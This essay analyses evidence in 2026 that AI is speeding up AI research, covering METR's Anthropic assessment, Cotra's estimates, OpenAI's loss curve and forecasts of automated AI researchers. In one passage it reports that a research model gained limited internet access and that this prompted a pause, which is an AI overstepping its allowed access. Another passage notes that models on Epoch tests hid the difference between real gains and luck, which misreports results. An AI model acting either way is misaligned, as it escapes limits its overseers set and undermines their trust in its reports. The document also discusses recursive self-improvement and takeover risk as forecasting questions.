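The difference in level may be smaller than it looks, because METR bases its task lengths on people new to each project. If OpenAI's hours refer to staff who know the code, who may be 5 to 18 times as fast, a task that takes them two hours could count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. Familiarity with the code can't explain why the horizon grew more slowly, though a change in the tasks that researchers handed over might.

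OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60 people with the agents are worth 100 without them, an uplift of about 1.7. The uplift would be lower still in Greenblatt's serial sense. These answers are also self-reports, but being asked to give up colleagues probably makes people think harder than being asked for a multiplier. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

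### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these studies examine people or tasks, and converting their results into a speed of AI progress requires guesses such as Greenblatt's exponents. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, started instead from how fast the company's models were improving.

In August Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before, because models had outgrown its most concrete tests. METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to extracts in a post by Mowshowitz, METR's staff could see information including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency, spending on agents and internal polls. They also interviewed about 15 key people.

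Their main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends partly on three models that outsiders have never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic had calculated a speedup of about 1.7 without the newest internal models. The unreleased models continued the faster trend, which makes it hard to argue that there was a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue this.

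METR's overall judgement was less precise than its statistical estimates. It thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. On those figures, Anthropic is now progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before, and would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

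Anthropic's staff told METR that AI systems were mostly assisting people and not yet making many of the advances by themselves, though there were signs that this would soon change. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

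METR also looked for limits on algorithms, compute and data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, and found no significant ones. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

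So accepting the 80% requires trusting METR, and there are decent grounds for some trust. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the companies give it access to their models and free use of them. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. But its researchers disagreed, and thought that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who can't see that evidence should probably treat the 1.9 as a measurement and the 80% as an informed opinion.

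### Other explanations for the doubling

METR mentioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the estimated acceleration too high. If Anthropic's normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR used, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

Reasoning models complicate the baseline further. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. On three of them, the best fit was one straight line for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it covers both kinds of model. If a company's rate rose from 1 to 2.5 halfway through such a period and then stayed there, its average would be 1.75, and its later rate would look like a 1.4-fold acceleration even if AI had not helped with the research. Epoch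 also found a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, which would raise the baseline and partly cancel this effect. Reasoning models might therefore explain some of the 1.9, but they don't easily explain why progress was still faster with the models of late 2026.

The benchmarks may also overstate the models' progress. The three Epoch measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train on similar problems. Epoch's fourth measure, built from machine-learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models. Anthropic might also tune its models to the benchmarks in AECI, its own index. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises this possibility for Mythos Preview, and adds that the model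 may have been unusually large. METR is confident that growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which is a reasonable answer to the point about size. There is no equally good answer to the point about tuning, and METR accepted that AECI could exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to verify.

Finally, Anthropic is only one company, and OpenAI's figures show a smaller speedup. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indexes and periods don't match exactly, but a doubling would still be easy to see. OpenAI may be getting less from its AI systems, or METR's baseline may have been slower than the industry's usual pace since reasoning models appeared. Either would be a reason not to assume that AI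 has doubled the pace of progress everywhere.

Revenue is a check on AI progress that doesn't depend on benchmark scores, though changes in each company's share of the total can distort it. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd 2026) reports that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company had sped up.

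### Cotra's calculation from doubled progress to tenfold labour

Suppose that METR is right and AI has doubled Anthropic's pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must then be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than two. Cotra, who wrote the 2020 biological anchors report, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Her calculation is Greenblatt's run backwards, with one addition:

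1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** Training compute is growing no faster than before, so algorithms have to make up the whole difference. If they account for two-thirds of progress, they must be improving 2.5 times as fast, and if they account for half, 3 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. **From algorithms to labour.** If researchers and compute for experiments matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour must have risen by the square of the gain in algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 times.
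3. **Harder ideas.** Faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner. A company that keeps going at the new pace needs more and more labour, while it goes on hiring at about the old rate, so AI has to supply the growing difference. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times.

She suggests picturing the result as each researcher working in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Ten people outside would get much less done than one person in such a bubble.

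The answer depends heavily on how large the acceleration is. The table shows the first two steps repeated for METR's central estimate and for the lowest and highest values that would not have surprised METR. The calculations assume that algorithms account for two-thirds of progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace | Pace of algorithms | Labour speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 times | 2.1 times |
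| 1.9 times | 2.35 times | 5.5 times |
| 3 times | 4 times | 16 times |

If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, the middle figure drops from 5.5 to about 4.3. Cotra says that substantially more or less than 10 is plausible, and this range supports that. Even the lowest figure is above Greenblatt's April guess of 1.55.

Cotra notes that 10 fits surprisingly well with the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR suspects that people in such polls estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI, which overstates uplift when AI has changed which tasks they choose. When OpenAI's staff were asked what they would give up, their answers implied a figure closer to 1.7. A range as wide as 2 to 16 would also have been consistent with most answers Anthropic's staff might have given.

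The most alarming part is the extrapolation that if faster research yields better models, and better models speed up research further, the pace should keep rising. Cotra's naive version of this leads to superintelligence within a year. In round numbers, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as it would have made in two years at the old pace. If the pace doubles again with every further two years' worth of progress, the next two years' worth, at four times the old pace, would take six months, the two after that three months, and so on. These periods add up to one year, as in Solomonoff's example of computers that design faster computers.

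Cotra extrapolates from a single observed doubling, assuming that it will repeat on schedule. The same measurements would fit a company whose pace increased once, when good coding agents arrived, and then stayed at 1.9 times the old rate. Results from a few more models should distinguish these cases. If the pace is steady, AECI would keep rising by about the same number of points each quarter, whereas if Cotra's extrapolation is right, the quarterly gain would double within months.

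### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, measures the company's base models by their loss on OpenAI's own code rather than by benchmarks. Base models are models fresh from pretraining, and these had not trained on the code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started producing the groundbreaking mathematics of 2026.

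Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Under standard scaling laws, the decline should have slowed, because the same growth in compute brings smaller reductions as the loss shrinks.

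The sevenfold figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast, because the loss doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI made most of its progress after pretraining, by teaching models to reason, so the baseline was nearly flat. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the measured loss if nobody corrects for it. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen code to test on.

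The loss data still provide evidence of acceleration from a second company, and a base model's loss is harder to improve artificially by training for tests. But they are much weaker evidence that AI caused the acceleration. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the steep fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. He adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. In OpenAI's survey, a pretraining researcher who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra gave an example in which the main idea was the researcher's own but began to work well only after the company's coding agent suggested a change.

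## The forecasts of 2026 and the disagreement that remains

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Within eight days, several well-known forecasters said that AI could take over AI research in 2027 or within a couple of years. Less than a year earlier, some had pushed their dates back. Others who follow AI just as closely still expect it to take much longer.

### Dates given between May and November

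Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave his forecast in May, well before METR's assessment. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) put the chance at more than 60% that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor, with no human involved, by the end of 2028. He relied mainly on public tests. AI systems' scores for reproducing the results of published papers had risen from about 21% to 95.5% in fifteen months. On a test of improving small language models through further training, AI systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions human researchers had made.

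Clark argued that AI research is mostly methodical work, in which people make a system bigger, see what breaks and fix it. AI could therefore move the field forward without radical ideas, though more slowly. AlphaGo had startled Go players with its 37th move in a famous game, and ten years later no more impressive machine invention had replaced that move as the standard example. Clark counted this as weak evidence against his view. Four months later OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

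The AI Futures Project changed its dates more often. In December 2025 it put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland had made a similar change. In August Lifland and colleagues reported that they had hardly changed their dates. On 10 November they all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027.

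Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made ChatGPT possible, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an interview in which he gave about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He had changed his mind because of two recent developments, METR's report and AI's results on research problems in mathematics and computer science. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he also cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and does about 40% now.

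Dwarkesh Patel's forecasts in the table come from Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* and The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, with an older one from the Limitless Podcast. Christiano's earlier odds come from Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. Scott Alexander's are from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, and Ege Erdil's are from the November debate with Kokotajlo.

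| Forecaster | Forecast | Condition | Earlier view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark (May) | Over 60% by the end of 2028 for AI research without humans | None stated | — |
| Alexander (2026) | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs: 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None stated | — |
| AI Futures Project (November) | SAR likely in 2027; 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Kokotajlo in August: 50% for SAR before 2029 |
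| Lifland (November) | Median for SAR in 2027 | The same | About 2030 |
| Patel (November) | AI equal to the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to the best experts in every field by 2030 | None stated | 60% for AGI by 2040 |
| Christiano (November) | About one in three for superintelligence within a year | No slowdown | 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 |
| Mowshowitz (November) | SAR in 2027 less likely than not, but not by much | None stated | — |
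| Erdil (November) | About 20% for AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation | None stated | — |

Clark's 60% and Erdil's 20% both cover the period up to the end of 2028, but Clark's threshold is lower because an AI system could build its successor without outperforming every expert in every field. Alexander's median is 2034, but he gives the years up to 2027 and the years after 2045 a 25% chance each. He says he does not know how much AI-driven research will speed up, and that it could fizzle out for lack of compute or "go vertical". He also expects employers to take time to adopt AI. Once AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, he sees an even chance that it will be doing half of them in less than ten years.

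### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimates for Anthropic to calculate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. They credited AI with 80% of the gain from the 1.9-fold acceleration. They put this five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste at a steady rate | July or September 2027 |
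| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree quite well, but the methods are far from independent, because they draw largely on information about the same company. In a typical run of the full model that survives the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, an assumption that is hard to accept. In Epoch AI's tests that autumn, some models could not tell a real improvement from luck, or hid the difference. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, but they would have to be much better for the full model's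 February date to hold. When the group also required a slower speedup of 1.2-fold in May 2026, the model gave later dates.

The 1.7-fold figure surprised everyone in the group. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. Either the model forecast progress that was too slow, or the measurement is too high. Someone who really believed the 4% would have put the odds against a 1.7-fold speedup at 24 to 1 or more. To move to even odds, they would need METR's result to be at least 24 times as likely if the speedup was real as if it was smaller. METR's report is probably not that decisive, since its own writers would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3.

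But the 4% came from a model with known weaknesses, and a sensible person would have started from a higher figure. Lifland and colleagues now think the model itself was wrong, though they could not establish why. That is a good reason to abandon the old dates, but it gives less support to the new ones, which the group published quickly because it thought the subject urgent.

### What the sceptics dispute

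The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quotes Gary Marcus, who dismissed *AI 2027* as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Marcus's doubts about language models have often been reasonable, but he misjudged AI's prospects in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast the kind of progress AI later made, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told the newspaper that he disagreed with the scenario's dates but thought it had started a useful discussion.

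Arvind Narayanan disagrees with the forecasters less than people often suppose. He thinks AI is best understood as a normal technology, one that people will adapt to over time, "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. His view is compatible with Clark's forecast for AI research, but it conflicts with the belief that most people's work would vanish soon afterwards.

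Ramez Naam's objection is the most specific, because it concerns numbers anyone can check. Naam compares forecasts with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would have predicted. Anyone who predicts a SAR in 2027 should be able to explain why AI's performance on real work will catch up with the forecasts so quickly.

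One possible answer is that Anthropic is ahead. Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic, because the company has not published anything as detailed as OpenAI has. METR's evidence comes from Anthropic, and METR made no such assessment at the companies Naam relies on, so Naam and METR could both be right. If they are, the date of a SAR would depend on the fastest company, and OpenAI's slower progress would be only a weak reason to expect a delay.

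### Todd's scores for eighteen months of forecasts

Most of the forecasts in the table can't be scored yet, but many narrower ones can. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

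| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
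| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

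The largest miss, about 28 years, is in the last row. That forecast comes from a survey of researchers who had published at leading conferences. Similar researchers gave very different dates for human-level AI depending on how the question was worded. Todd did little better, giving a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. The researchers answered the survey nearly two years before METR's assessment, so it doesn't establish whether the field as a whole has changed its dates as the people in the table of forecasts have.

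Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test is a doubling, and the next doubling takes the score to 8%. Forecasters who expect another two points each time will be far too low within a few steps.

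Several of the misses Todd lists may come from one mistake, since anyone who wrongly expected the faster trend to fade in 2025 would have forecast too little progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons. Not every forecaster made that mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on a test of hacking, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

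Forecasters also did well on the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Todd may even have been too optimistic about revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. So people underestimated how well AI would do on tests and how much customers would pay for it, but not how quickly it would change the rest of the economy. Fully automated research falls somewhere between these cases, because it needs both the abilities that the tests measure and the judgement and reliability whose absence has kept AI from taking over most jobs.

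The record of *AI 2027* is probably the best guide to how far to trust the AI Futures Project's new dates. In August the group estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which starts in April 2025 and reaches superintelligence 32 months later, at the end of 2027. At the estimated pace, this would take 36 to 46 months, putting superintelligence between spring 2028 and early 2029. Many readers in 2025 thought the group's forecast was absurdly aggressive, but its error so far has been modest.

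### Whether a change of mind is evidence

The forecasters of 2026 are not independent, so their shared move to earlier dates is weaker evidence than it would be if eight people had examined the question separately. Kokotajlo and Alexander wrote *AI 2027* together, Patel interviewed Christiano and hosted the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, and nearly all of them read the same company reports. Even Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which explained why Anthropic's official prediction was unlikely to come true, thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion.

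Statisticians have a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions. If *n* forecasters are equally good and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is worth as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With eight people and a correlation of 0.7, that is about 1.4. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, but even at 0.3 the eight would be worth fewer than three.

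METR's report is the most obvious shared source. Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest single influence on their new dates, and it was one of Christiano's two main reasons, yet Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it. If METR has misjudged how much AI contributed, several forecasts are wrong together. Even then, the wait would not necessarily be decades. In August, before the report, Kokotajlo already gave a SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Clark had relied mainly on public data, and Patel changed position largely because of mathematics. The redacted report therefore explains much of the move from about 2029 to 2027, but very little of the much larger move from the middle of the century to the next few years.

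Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should not have needed the report even for the smaller move, because METR mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. Probability theory supports part of this complaint. If someone gave a SAR in 2027 a 30% chance and was 80% sure that METR would find a doubling, then learning that METR had found one could raise the forecast to at most 30/80, or 37.5%. A much larger rise means either that the finding surprised the forecaster or that the forecaster had not thought through the implications of earlier evidence. Mowshowitz suspects the latter and worries that some people are now overreacting.

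Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates in the opposite direction the previous winter. In January 2026 Lifland's median for AGI was January 2035. By November every member of the group gave at least a 35% chance that TED-AI, the group's definition of AGI, would arrive before 2028. A change that large in ten months shows that their method is very sensitive to a few measurements, and next year's measurements could move the dates again. To their credit, they explained both changes in public. Forecasters who follow the evidence should expect to revise their dates in both directions. One whose date moved steadily one way would be easier to fault, since anyone could have predicted the next change.

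People in the AI industry have financial reasons to talk up rapid progress, and investors like to hear about it. On an earnings call on 28 October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was already speeding up how the company trains and releases models, and that he expected recursive self-improvement to bring further acceleration within a year, according to therandomarchivist's *2027*. HotAir's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee told Patel in October that AI would beat people at AI research within nine months. The employee cited inside information but would not describe it, so outsiders cannot weigh it. Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders would turn nine months into nine to twenty-seven, or some time between July 2027 and January 2029.

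Safety organisations have incentives too. Infobae cites Gizmodo's observation that some of them raise money and that urgency helps them do so, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to leave the matter there, which seems fair. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) acknowledges that he has no quantitative model of the risk of AI taking control, and that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of the leading AI companies have also asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. People who only wanted to raise the value of their shares would be unlikely to ask for that, though some may hope that rules would hold back competitors.

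On balance, the change in opinion deserves some weight, mostly because people who began with different views were surprised in the same direction by results that others can check. But someone who has already taken into account the mathematics, the time horizons and METR's assessment learns little more from hearing that Christiano and Patel found them alarming.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

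Christiano's one-third and the AI Futures Project's 2027 apply only if companies do not deliberately slow down. To get the chance that something will actually happen, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and what it would achieve. Suppose that a SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is

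0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%.

"Likely in 2027" then becomes slightly less likely than not, although nothing about the technology has changed. This condition alone could explain part of the gap between the AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz, who puts the chance below 50%.

OpenAI paused some of its AI development twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). These pauses don't change a forecast for 2027 much, because together they lasted less than four weeks and affected one company. A pause of the same length would matter more during an intelligence explosion, because if research were running ten times as fast as before, stopping for a month would delay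 ten months of progress at the old pace.

Limits on ability would work differently from pauses. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). Under such an agreement, the date of superintelligence would depend on how long the safety work takes, which none of the usual models predicts.

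The effect of a limit would also depend on how capability is measured. OpenAI suggested using a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this misses much of what makes models capable and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own history supports him. Its models improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their loss hardly changed, so companies could keep to a limit on loss and still build a SAR.

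Whether anyone will accept a binding limit is a political question. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with caveats about China and chip controls. China rejected the call, according to coverage listed in Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. The largest companies also jointly committed at the White House to police themselves. Christiano doubts that progress will slow on its own. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he told a Toronto audience there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown coming within four years. But he also thinks it fairly likely that people will have to slow AI down deliberately, and he worries that a company that paused while holding a very powerful model might have it stolen. In that case, the pause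 could barely delay superintelligence and change only who reaches it first.
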